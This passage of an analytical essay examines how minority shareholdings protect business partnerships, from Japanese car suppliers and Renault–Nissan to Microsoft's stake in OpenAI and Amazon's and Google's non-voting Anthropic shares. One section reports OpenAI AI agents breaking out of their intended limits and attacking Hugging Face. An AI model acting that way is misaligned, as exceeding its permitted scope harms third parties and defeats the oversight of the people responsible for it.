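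Board seats seem to matter less than one might expect. According to Minnick and Raman (2014), Fee and colleagues found that customers were more likely to sit on a supplier's board if they owned shares in it. In Allen and Phillips' sample, purchasers gained board seats in 59% of cases, but the companies whose boards they joined did no better than the rest, and their investment grew by less after controlling for other factors. One possible reason is that managers show less initiative when a powerful partner watches them closely. If so, a partner can get most of the benefits of a stake without helping to run the company.

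### Governments as minority shareholders

A company that builds a power station or pipeline abroad has an unusually severe hold-up problem. Once it has spent the money, it cannot move the asset, and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. In *Minority Rules*, James and Vaaler (2018) studied 1,373 infrastructure projects announced in 95 countries between 1990 and 2012 to see whether private investors feel safer when the government owns part of the project.

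James and Vaaler measured each project's risk by the share of its funding that came from its owners. Lenders to these projects can usually claim only the project's own assets and income, so they lend less when they expect trouble, and the owners have to put in more. For example, if a $1 billion power station would normally borrow $700 million, worried lenders might offer only $600 million. The owners' share would then rise from 30% to 40%, and James and Vaaler would count the project as riskier.

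Projects were riskier by this measure in countries where governments could easily change their policies. A minority government stake reduced this added risk, most strongly when the government held between 21% and 40%.

James and Vaaler explain this by arguing that a government's stake may both reassure and worry private investors. They may be reassured that the government will lose money along with everyone else if it changes the terms, but worried that it may interfere in how managers run the project, perhaps to keep prices low or create jobs. Where policies are already stable, investors need little reassurance and mainly worry about interference. Where policies are unstable, a substantial stake is reassuring as long as it stops short of control.

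James and Vaaler measured what lenders believed when a project was announced, not whether governments later kept their promises. Lenders might also have offered more because they expected a government to rescue a project it partly owned, rather than because they expected it to keep its promises. Papua New Guinea's government held about 20% of the Bougainville copper mine, one of the projects James and Vaaler mention, and still renegotiated the tax terms in 1974, after copper prices had risen. It gained far more from higher taxes than it lost as a shareholder.

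### Companies that take stakes are different

The main weakness of this evidence is that companies do not take stakes at random. A car maker may buy shares in the suppliers whose parts are hardest to replace, and would protect them in a slump even without the shares. A drug company may invest in the laboratory it knows is most promising, which would have grown quickly anyway. Ahmadjian and Oxley compare each supplier with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between suppliers but not differences in how they would have coped with a slump. Allen and Phillips match companies by industry and size, but cannot match them on prospects that only the purchaser could see. Conversely, if companies take stakes mainly in their riskiest relationships, a stake that works well may only bring such a relationship up to the average, and a simple comparison would miss the benefit. The estimates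 are therefore an unreliable guide to what would happen if a particular pair of companies added a shareholding to their contract.

Freeman deals with this problem better, though for a different type of ownership. Among 20,792 pairs of American customers and suppliers from 1976 to 2010, she looked for cases in which a financial institution with a large stake in the customer merged with one that had a large stake in the supplier. The merger gave the two companies a common investor that neither had chosen, and they became more likely to keep trading with each other. Companies with more owners in common also tended to have higher valuations and more patents, so the shared owners were probably not just prolonging bad relationships.

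This is good evidence that ownership can strengthen a supply relationship, but an investor with shares in both companies wants both to do well. If one profits at the other's expense, the investor gains on one holding and loses on the other. A cloud company that owns 15% of a lab still keeps all of its own profits, so its incentives change much less.

### Volkswagen and Suzuki

In December 2009, Volkswagen agreed to buy 19.9% of Suzuki for about ¥222 billion, and Suzuki used part of the money to buy about 1.5% of Volkswagen. Volkswagen wanted help with small cars and with India, where Suzuki led the market, while Suzuki wanted access to engine and hybrid technology that it could not afford to develop alone. The cross-holding was supposed to give each company a reason to stay once it had what it needed.

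Within two years Volkswagen and Suzuki had fallen out, partly over how much influence Volkswagen's stake gave it. In its annual report, Volkswagen described Suzuki as a company whose financial and operating decisions it could significantly influence. Suzuki, which regarded itself as an equal partner, objected. Suzuki also complained that Volkswagen was not sharing the technology Suzuki had expected. In 2011 Suzuki arranged to buy diesel engines from Fiat, and Volkswagen accused it of breaking their agreement.

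The shares did little to discourage either company from harming the other. If Suzuki's choice of engines had cost Volkswagen €1 billion, Suzuki would have lost only about €15 million on its 1.5% stake. Volkswagen had more to lose from a weaker Suzuki, but it did not have to forfeit anything if it withheld its technology.

Suzuki went to arbitration in November 2011 after Volkswagen refused to sell back its shares in the company. For almost four years, Volkswagen remained Suzuki's largest shareholder even though the two rivals no longer worked together. In August 2015 the tribunal ruled that Suzuki could end the partnership and that Volkswagen had to sell its stake. It also found that Suzuki had broken part of the agreement, and the companies settled Volkswagen's claim for damages the following year.

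Suzuki bought the shares back for about ¥460 billion, more than twice what Volkswagen had paid. Volkswagen made a large profit even though the partnership had failed almost completely, because Suzuki's share price depended much more on its car sales than on its relationship with Volkswagen. The stake had become the main subject of the dispute, and both companies' remedies came from their contract.

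### Renault and Nissan

Renault rescued Nissan from heavy debts in 1999 by buying 36.8% of it, and later raised its stake above 43%. The shares protected Renault's investment by giving it enough votes to put its own managers in charge. The new managers soon decided to sell most of Nissan's holdings in other companies, including suppliers. Those stakes had been stable for years, but they protected suppliers much less once Nissan's managers no longer felt bound by the old obligations.

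Nissan bought 15% of Renault in 2002, so each company then owned shares in the other. But Nissan could not vote its shares, because French law bars a company from voting shares it holds in its own controlling shareholder. Both companies had a financial interest in each other's success, but Nissan had almost no say in Renault's decisions, while Renault did have a say in Nissan's.

The partnership lasted, and the companies saved money by buying parts together and sharing designs. But Nissan found the imbalance harder to accept as it recovered and outsold Renault. In 2015 the French government, itself a large shareholder in Renault, increased its voting power there, and Nissan feared that the government would interfere in its affairs too. Nissan could threaten to raise its stake in Renault to 25%, at which point Japanese law would cancel Renault's votes in Nissan.

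That December, Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's governance. If it broke the promise, Nissan could buy more Renault shares and so carry out its threat. Of the arrangements in these cases, this comes closest to a forfeitable pledge, because Renault stood to lose valuable votes for breaking a specific promise. It worked because of a rule about votes, and the money Nissan had invested in Renault mattered little.

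Renault and Nissan continued to argue over control. After the 2018 arrest of Carlos Ghosn, who had led both companies, Renault proposed a full merger and Nissan resisted. In 2023 they agreed to hold 15% of each other with equal votes. Renault moved a further 28.4% of Nissan into a French trust, which would neutralise most of the votes attached to those shares until Renault sold them. In March 2025 the companies lowered the minimum stake each had to hold in the other to 10%.

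The shares clearly helped at the beginning, when Renault would probably not have invested without them. They may also have kept the companies together through quarrels that would have ended a looser partnership. But for much of the time after 2015, the companies negotiated over the shares themselves, which took attention away from building cars.

### Which cases resemble an AI lab and its cloud supplier

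The research alliances are the closest match to Big Tech's stakes in AI labs. A large company buys shares directly from a business that spends heavily on research, and the two agree to work on products that neither can describe in advance. But the partners in Allen and Phillips' study were much further apart in size. Where the two companies had a business tie, the median company receiving the investment had assets worth 1.3% of the purchaser's, whereas Anthropic's market value at its listing was roughly a third of Amazon's. A small company may also invest more because a famous partner has vouched for it, but Anthropic has little need for that.

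In Japan, the partner with more bargaining power held a small, one-way stake in a more vulnerable company that had made specialised investments. A lab that has fitted its software to a cloud company's chips is in a similar position to the vulnerable company. But Japanese car makers bought from the companies they partly owned, whereas a cloud company mainly sells to the lab. The lab's equivalent of a slump would be a chip shortage, in which the cloud company has to decide which customers to supply first. The cloud company may also want the scarce chips for its own models, a conflict that a car maker choosing between two brake suppliers does not have.

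Like host governments, cloud companies control something that the other side cannot easily replace once it has invested. But a lab can sue a cloud company and can move some of its work to another cloud. This makes the lab more like an investor in a country with stable policies, where James and Vaaler would expect a government's stake to offer little reassurance and raise worries about interference. The 21% to 40% range in their results therefore should not serve as a target for cloud companies' stakes.

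The car makers' cross-holdings are the least similar, because Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's stakes in the labs appear to run only one way, and the car makers' largest disputes were about control. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, so they could not use their shares to replace its managers the way Renault did at Nissan. Volkswagen's experience is still relevant, because its stake doubled in value while the partnership collapsed. A cloud company that treated a successful lab badly could make a similar profit.

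## What Microsoft's stake in OpenAI protects

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 without gaining the power to choose its directors. It negotiated other rights alongside the investment, including a licence to OpenAI's models, a share of its revenue and a large cloud contract. The two companies have renegotiated these rights several times, and most do not seem to depend on Microsoft keeping its shares.

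### From $1 billion to a quarter of the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), OpenAI promised Microsoft part of its future profits, capped at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's spending on computing power went back to Microsoft.

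Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the 2023 investment would run for several years and provide supercomputers as well as capital (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, 2023). By 2024 Microsoft's total had passed $13 billion, more than $12 billion of it after the first deal. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Bing search engine, and sold access to them through Azure.

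Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit kept control of AGI, and its board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. This protected the nonprofit's mission, because an investor would not automatically get to use an extraordinarily powerful system. But it also gave OpenAI hold-up power, since it could threaten to declare AGI early and cut Microsoft off.

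In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to provide any new capacity before buying it elsewhere.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' profits. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion, or around ten times what it had invested. Without OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

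The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. They excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. Until AGI, the rights remained exclusive, and OpenAI could offer its API products, which let other companies build its models into their own software, only through Azure.

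Microsoft had separate rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models. These rights would last through 2030 or until AGI, whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. It did not include model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those after its research rights ended.

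OpenAI could no longer declare that it had reached AGI without verification by an independent expert panel. AGI would end both Microsoft's research rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early. The verification requirement addressed this temptation, which Williamson also saw in cash hostages.

OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At that rate, the commitment would equal more than ten years of revenue from OpenAI. Without Microsoft's right of first refusal, OpenAI could bargain more easily with other suppliers, who have little reason to prepare an offer if Microsoft can take the business anyway.

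Microsoft could now try to build AGI itself, alone or with other companies. The agreement limited how much computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's intellectual property before OpenAI had declared AGI. But the limits were far above what developers were using to train leading models at the time, so they would restrict Microsoft, a potential competitor with access to OpenAI's weights and code, only if it trained much larger models.

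### What changed in April 2026

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* (2026). It also made Amazon the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for businesses.

Microsoft publicly welcomed the deal, saying in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft stock in focus as OpenAI deal gets reworked* (2026) that its agreements had always contemplated such partnerships and that its exclusive licence remained in place. Privately, it considered suing for breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a republished *Financial Times* report. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained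 in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) said in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it could now sell all its products through any cloud. New products would still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not or would not support what they needed. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

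OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. The Irish Times puts this at 20% and says it includes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. These payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, subject to a cap. OpenAI calls it a "total cap", but a person familiar with the deal thought it was probably annual. Neither company has published the amount.

The amendment also removed the AGI clause, so OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's access by reaching AGI, and the expert panel has little left to decide. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. OpenAI is also winding down transfers of its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise its models.

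These appear to be the latest terms. Neither 2026 announcement mentioned a change to the $250 billion Azure commitment or to Microsoft's freedom to develop AGI.

### What would remain if Microsoft sold its shares

Microsoft's shares give it some legal rights as well as a claim on OpenAI's value. OpenAI's for-profit company is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect a company's records. Shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. Courts give directors a lot of freedom in striking that balance, so this right is much weaker than the right to elect directors.

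| Source | What Microsoft has | Effect of April 2026 | If Microsoft sold all its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | A claim on OpenAI's value (24% in September 2026) | None | Ends, in exchange for the sale price |
| Shares | Legal rights to inspect records and sue directors | None | Ends |
| Licence | Use of models and products through 2032 | No longer exclusive | Remains |
| Licence | Use of research methods | OpenAI is winding down transfers | Remains for whatever OpenAI still transfers |
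| Cloud contract | $250 billion of Azure purchases | No announced change | Remains |
| Cloud contract | Distribution of OpenAI's products | First launch replaces exclusivity over API products | Remains |
| Revenue agreement | 20% of OpenAI's revenue | Runs through 2030, with a cap | Remains |

The last column is based on the companies' summaries, in which none of the contractual rights is conditional on Microsoft remaining a shareholder. The full contracts are not public and could include such a condition.

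Contracts also bring Microsoft money sooner than its shares do. If OpenAI sells $1 billion of services through Amazon's cloud and spends $600 million providing them, Microsoft receives $200 million under the revenue agreement, even though a competitor hosts the services. That leaves OpenAI with $200 million of profit, and Microsoft's 24% share of that is $48 million. Microsoft would receive the $48 million only if OpenAI paid it out, though investors' expectations of future profits could raise the value of the shares by much more.

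The contracts still depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. According to Prior, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026, about a quarter of the year's revenue from the relationship. If OpenAI became insolvent, Microsoft would have a better claim as a creditor than as a shareholder. Its right to use the models could then be its most valuable protection, if it already had the weights and code and a bankruptcy court let it keep using them.

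### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, but the directors did not seek its consent and told it only shortly before the public announcement.

As an investor, Microsoft could do very little. It had no board seat and could not vote to replace the directors. Its financial claim was on a subsidiary whose rules put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. It could have sued, but a case would have taken months, and OpenAI's employees were deciding within days whether to stay.

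Microsoft had much more influence as a supplier and potential employer than through its stake. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Azure, and Microsoft had not yet provided all the funding it had promised in January. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had the rights and the people to continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared. On 20 November he announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees.

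More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within two days, OpenAI had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Microsoft helped reverse Altman's dismissal by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, which it could have done without owning any part of OpenAI. Its licence and computing power made the offer more credible, because the employees could expect to do similar work at Microsoft. Many employees also had their own reasons for wanting Altman back. They were loyal to him, and they hoped to sell some of their OpenAI shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. That deal would probably have fallen through if OpenAI had collapsed.

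If anything, Microsoft's investment gave it a reason not to carry out its plan to hire almost everyone at OpenAI. Doing so would have destroyed most of the investment's value, and Microsoft would have had to pay for a new lab. Nadella said he was willing to work with Altman at either company. The investment may therefore have worked as a hostage should, by making Microsoft keener to repair OpenAI than to absorb it. But it did not help Microsoft prevent Altman's dismissal.

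Microsoft obtained an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis. An observer can attend meetings and see confidential papers, so Microsoft could expect more warning if the directors considered dismissing Altman again, although it could not vote against the dismissal. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in the new board's progress. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time.

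### The Foundation chooses the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and notes that only the Foundation appoints the board. Microsoft's percentage is from October 2025, but the two still own similar amounts of OpenAI, and the Foundation has almost all the power over who runs it. The Foundation's board could dismiss Altman again without asking Microsoft.

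The Foundation's control is a condition of the agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website run by critics of the company, argues that this control is weak in practice because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. Those nine have to protect the mission and also seek a high valuation for investors. This could help Microsoft, which did not choose the directors but whose financial interests they have to consider.

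The agreement also required OpenAI to appoint another director who would serve only the Foundation. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. As Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026), Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. Microsoft gave up that kind of access to the company's board in 2024. Christiano can also vote at the Foundation, which Microsoft has never been able to do.

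### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint process for reviewing new models long before Microsoft had an observer seat. Microsoft (2023) explains in its *UK AI Safety Summit Response* that the companies set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product.

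For each review, staff at the two companies prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks. These covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outside organisations. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of any product that used one of them.

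It is much less clear whether the board could stop a release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a *New Yorker* investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also covers the test and notes that OpenAI's lead lawyer rejected allegations in the report it describes, but it is unclear whether he disputed the account of the test.

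If the account of the test is accurate, Microsoft's investment did not make it respect the joint process. A test on Bing users could help Microsoft compete with Google and might cost OpenAI little unless something went badly wrong. A 27% stake deters only conduct that costs OpenAI at least 3.7 times what Microsoft gains. Even when a release's expected loss to OpenAI is that large, the managers in charge may be too optimistic to notice. A shareholder also has no financial reason to worry about harm to users or the public that does not affect the value of its shares.

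*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes the test as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in 2023. The directors could punish their own chief executive for failures of oversight, but they had no comparable power over Microsoft.

OpenAI's leaders may have bypassed reviews too. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* (2026), Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers thought a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. AI Directory describes the board as OpenAI's own, though Murati may have meant the joint one.

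A joint review is much more useful if either company can block a release and each faces a penalty for ignoring the other's decision. The companies could have written such a penalty into the licence, for instance by suspending Microsoft's right to use any model it released without clearance. This would have worked like a forfeitable pledge. Neither company has said that the licence included such a penalty.

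It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) does not mention it or OpenAI. The framework requires Microsoft to test its own most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and to pause development and deployment if it cannot adequately reduce a risk. The same tests apply to another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft could therefore resell an OpenAI model, or adapt it lightly, without these tests, though its broader rules for all the AI systems it deploys would still apply.

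### Microsoft's options after the 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its AI agents had broken out of their intended limits, and paused some training. In the best-known case, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Microsoft had a financial interest in OpenAI's response because another incident could damage the value of its stake in OpenAI and its customers' trust in the models it resells.

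On 14 September, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct about keeping humans in control of very advanced AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code will guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. The code is a commitment about Microsoft's own work and gives the company no new power over OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft used its existing rights to press OpenAI for changes.

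Those rights would not have given it much power. As a shareholder, Microsoft could have asked for records or threatened to sue the directors. It could also have stopped offering a model on Azure, if its contract allowed. But since April, OpenAI has been free to sell through other clouds, so Microsoft's refusal would have reduced OpenAI's sales without keeping the model off the market. When OpenAI's API products were exclusive to Azure, the same refusal could have been close to a veto. The April amendment made OpenAI less vulnerable to hold-up but also removed a way for Microsoft to block an unsafe release.

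The end of most research transfers may have helped safety in a different way. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights covered models OpenAI intended only for internal use, so Microsoft might have had access to a model that OpenAI had judged too dangerous to release. OpenAI now has more control over what leaves the company, although Microsoft can still receive whatever it needs to commercialise OpenAI's models.

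### A restraint on Microsoft or pressure on OpenAI?

Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as owning a stake in the company. Suppose Microsoft gave scarce chips to its own model-building team and OpenAI lost $5 billion of sales as a result. Microsoft would lose $1 billion of revenue share, unless OpenAI's other sales were enough to reach the cap, and its OpenAI shares would probably fall in value too. The revenue agreement therefore gives Microsoft an additional reason not to harm OpenAI's business until the payments end in 2030. The shares could provide some restraint for longer, especially while they are hard to sell. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic mit Rekord-Börsengang* (2026).

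The same financial interest gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to release products quickly. If OpenAI spent a year on extra safety tests and gave up the same $5 billion of sales, Microsoft's immediate loss would also be $1 billion. In the long run, the shares might make Microsoft more patient, because a serious accident could wipe out much of their value. The revenue agreement gives Microsoft less reason to be patient, because it receives its 20% whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, and nothing on sales after 2030.

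The cap affects how strong this pressure is. If it limits the total paid through 2030, and OpenAI will reach that limit anyway, a delay only means that Microsoft receives the same money later. If the cap is annual, Microsoft could permanently lose revenue share from a bad year. Without knowing the cap's size and type, it is hard to estimate how much a delay would cost Microsoft.

Microsoft also needs a way to influence OpenAI's decisions, and it does not appoint directors. Investors have had the most influence when OpenAI needed money or wanted to change a contract. Mint reports that in late 2024, several investors put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional for-profit structure. A year later, OpenAI had removed the cap on investors' profits and extended Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI. By April 2026, it had dropped the AGI clause,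 which had kept its most powerful technology under the nonprofit's control.

These changes are better evidence of commercial pressure than anything Microsoft has done with its rights as a shareholder. Some of them helped OpenAI, which gained the freedom to use other clouds. The AGI clause was a poor safeguard anyway, because it rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI early. OpenAI would also face commercial pressure even if Microsoft owned no shares. It has promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services and must pay for them whether or not its next model is safe to release.

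## What Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic protect

Amazon and Google together own a larger stake in Anthropic than Microsoft does in OpenAI, but neither Amazon nor Google can vote its shares. Their holdings were worth over $300 billion at the IPO offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*).

### How loans became Class N shares

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, Infobae reports. Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and later added $10 billion. Both relied heavily on convertible notes. Because the notes had low conversion prices, each $1 billion was worth about $16 billion or $40 billion at the offer price.

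Some of Amazon's notes became Class N stock in two steps. Amazon first converted them into preferred stock, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders in a sale or bankruptcy. The preferred stock had no votes either, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a summary of Amazon's quarterly report by the newsletter capefearadvisors. Amazon told Fortune that the conversion and Anthropic's Series G funding round had triggered an upward revaluation of its holding, which came to $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the listing, Amazon exchanged some preferred stock and some remaining notes for Class N shares.

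Google also bought $10 billion of Class N shares for cash, the full amount that a March 2026 agreement let it buy at the public offering price, NDTV Profit reports. The purchase reduced the value of the convertible notes Google could buy later, so it partly brought forward money Google had already agreed to make available.

At $83 a share, $10 billion buys about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable reports that Google's stake rose 1.1 percentage points, from 12.6% to 13.7%, even though the public offering diluted existing shareholders. The cash purchase explains only part of the increase, and Google's conversion of some of its notes probably explains the rest.

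Anthropic also gave Class N shares to the other buyers in its November private placement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Like Google, these companies rent out computing power or make the hardware for it.

Anthropic probably withholds votes from these suppliers to avoid a conflict of interest. A supplier with votes could help choose the directors who negotiate prices with it or decide how much business to give its competitors. The suppliers may also prefer non-voting shares, because competition authorities worry more about an investor that can influence a rival.

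The same reasoning would explain why Class N shares gain votes when they are sold to an outsider. A pension fund that bought Amazon's shares would have no chips to sell to Anthropic, so there would be little reason to deny it a vote. Because the buyer has to be unaffiliated, Amazon can't gain votes by moving the shares to a subsidiary. The rule would also have helped Google find buyers if US antitrust officials had gone ahead with a proposal to make it sell its stake.

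Each sale creates new votes, and the seller can influence who gets them. If Amazon sold its entire stake to one buyer, that buyer would have about a fifth of all Class A votes.

### How 14.7% can fit under a 12% cap

Infobae reports that Amazon's ownership is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Google holds 13.7%, so it could add about 200 million shares before reaching its cap, based on the same share count. Amazon holds 14.7%, which appears to be above its cap, although Amazon has chosen not to waive it.

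The two Amazon percentages probably use different share counts. The table shows how much the choice of share count matters. Its totals are approximate and come from the percentages and valuations in Anthropic's amended prospectus and from the company's listing.

| Shares counted | Total | Amazon's shares | Amazon's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the listing | 13.1 billion | 1.92 billion | 14.7% |
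| Outstanding, plus all shares from Amazon's remaining notes | 14.6 billion | 3.48 billion | 23.8% |
| Fully diluted, but Amazon keeps its notes | 18 billion | 1.92 billion | about 11% |
| Fully diluted, and Amazon converts its notes | 18 billion | 3.48 billion | about 19% |

If Amazon's contract measures the cap against a diluted total of at least 16 billion shares, 1.92 billion shares are within 12%. This is an inference, because the reports on the prospectus do not explain how the contract counts shares.

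The 23.8% figure assumes that Amazon converts all its remaining notes and nobody else converts anything. Amazon would receive another 1.56 billion shares, and the total number of shares would grow by the same amount.

According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon itself decided against a waiver. This suggests that Amazon can lift the cap on its own, perhaps after giving notice. If so, the cap does little to protect Anthropic, because the company it is meant to limit can remove it. Amazon may find the cap convenient because its notes already rise and fall with the share price, and converting them would not give it any votes.

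### The Trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust leaves three board seats for shareholders to fill. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote for those seats, so the other shareholders combined could not fill any of them against the founders' wishes.

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F share's number of votes adjusts to keep its weight at 50.1% when Anthropic issues more shares. Class A currently has about 7.4 billion votes, so the Class F share has slightly more. If Amazon created 1.92 billion new votes by selling all its shares to outsiders, the founders would gain about as many.

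Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot control it alone. If the founders have no majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. Public investors could then decide the outcome, but Amazon and Google still could not take part.

The Trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust acts through the directors it elects. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through Class E stock, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

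The founders' control could end while Anthropic is still independent. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would normally still elect four.

This structure mainly protects Anthropic from a takeover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges that it makes it harder to carry out an unwanted merger, make a tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from their holders) or remove directors. A cloud company could not buy control on the stock market and then direct Anthropic to use only that company's chips.

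While the founders keep the Class F share, the lack of votes on Class N stock adds fairly little to this protection. If all Class N stock, including Amazon's and Google's, had ordinary votes, the two companies would together have about 14% of the general vote. The restriction would matter much more once the Class F share was gone. If Class N stock could vote then, Amazon and Google would together have 28.4% of the vote, which could decide a close election in which many small shareholders did not vote.

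### What Amazon and Google gave up

NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board. Amazon therefore lacks even the access that Microsoft briefly had at OpenAI, and might not learn of a major decision until Anthropic announces it.

Amazon also gave up its right to be paid before ordinary shareholders when it converted notes and preferred stock. That right would matter only if Anthropic failed or lost most of its value. Amazon keeps some protection through its unconverted notes, which had a face value of $6.2 billion when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

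Anthropic warns shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If the directors delayed a model for six months for more safety tests, and this reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, Amazon's existing shares would lose about $7.4 billion, but Amazon could not vote against the delay.

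Class N shareholders do get a vote where the law requires one. Under Delaware law, a company generally needs the consent of a class of shareholders before it can change its charter in a way that specifically worsens that class's rights. Amazon and Google together hold almost two-thirds of Class N, so they could block such a change. For example, they could stop Anthropic from removing the rule that converts their shares into voting stock when they sell them. This power protects the value of their investment without giving them influence over how Anthropic develops or releases models.

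### Computing, funding and sales

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it uses less computing power than planned, it must pay the difference. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon also bears risk because it has built infrastructure around the partnership, including its Rainier data centre campus.

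Anthropic has committed to buy $121 billion of cloud computing from Google through 2033, according to Infobae. The figure was $111 billion in an earlier draft of the prospectus. Starting in 2028, Anthropic also plans to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. With those systems included, Anthropic's commitments for Google computing are more than twice its minimum commitment to Amazon.

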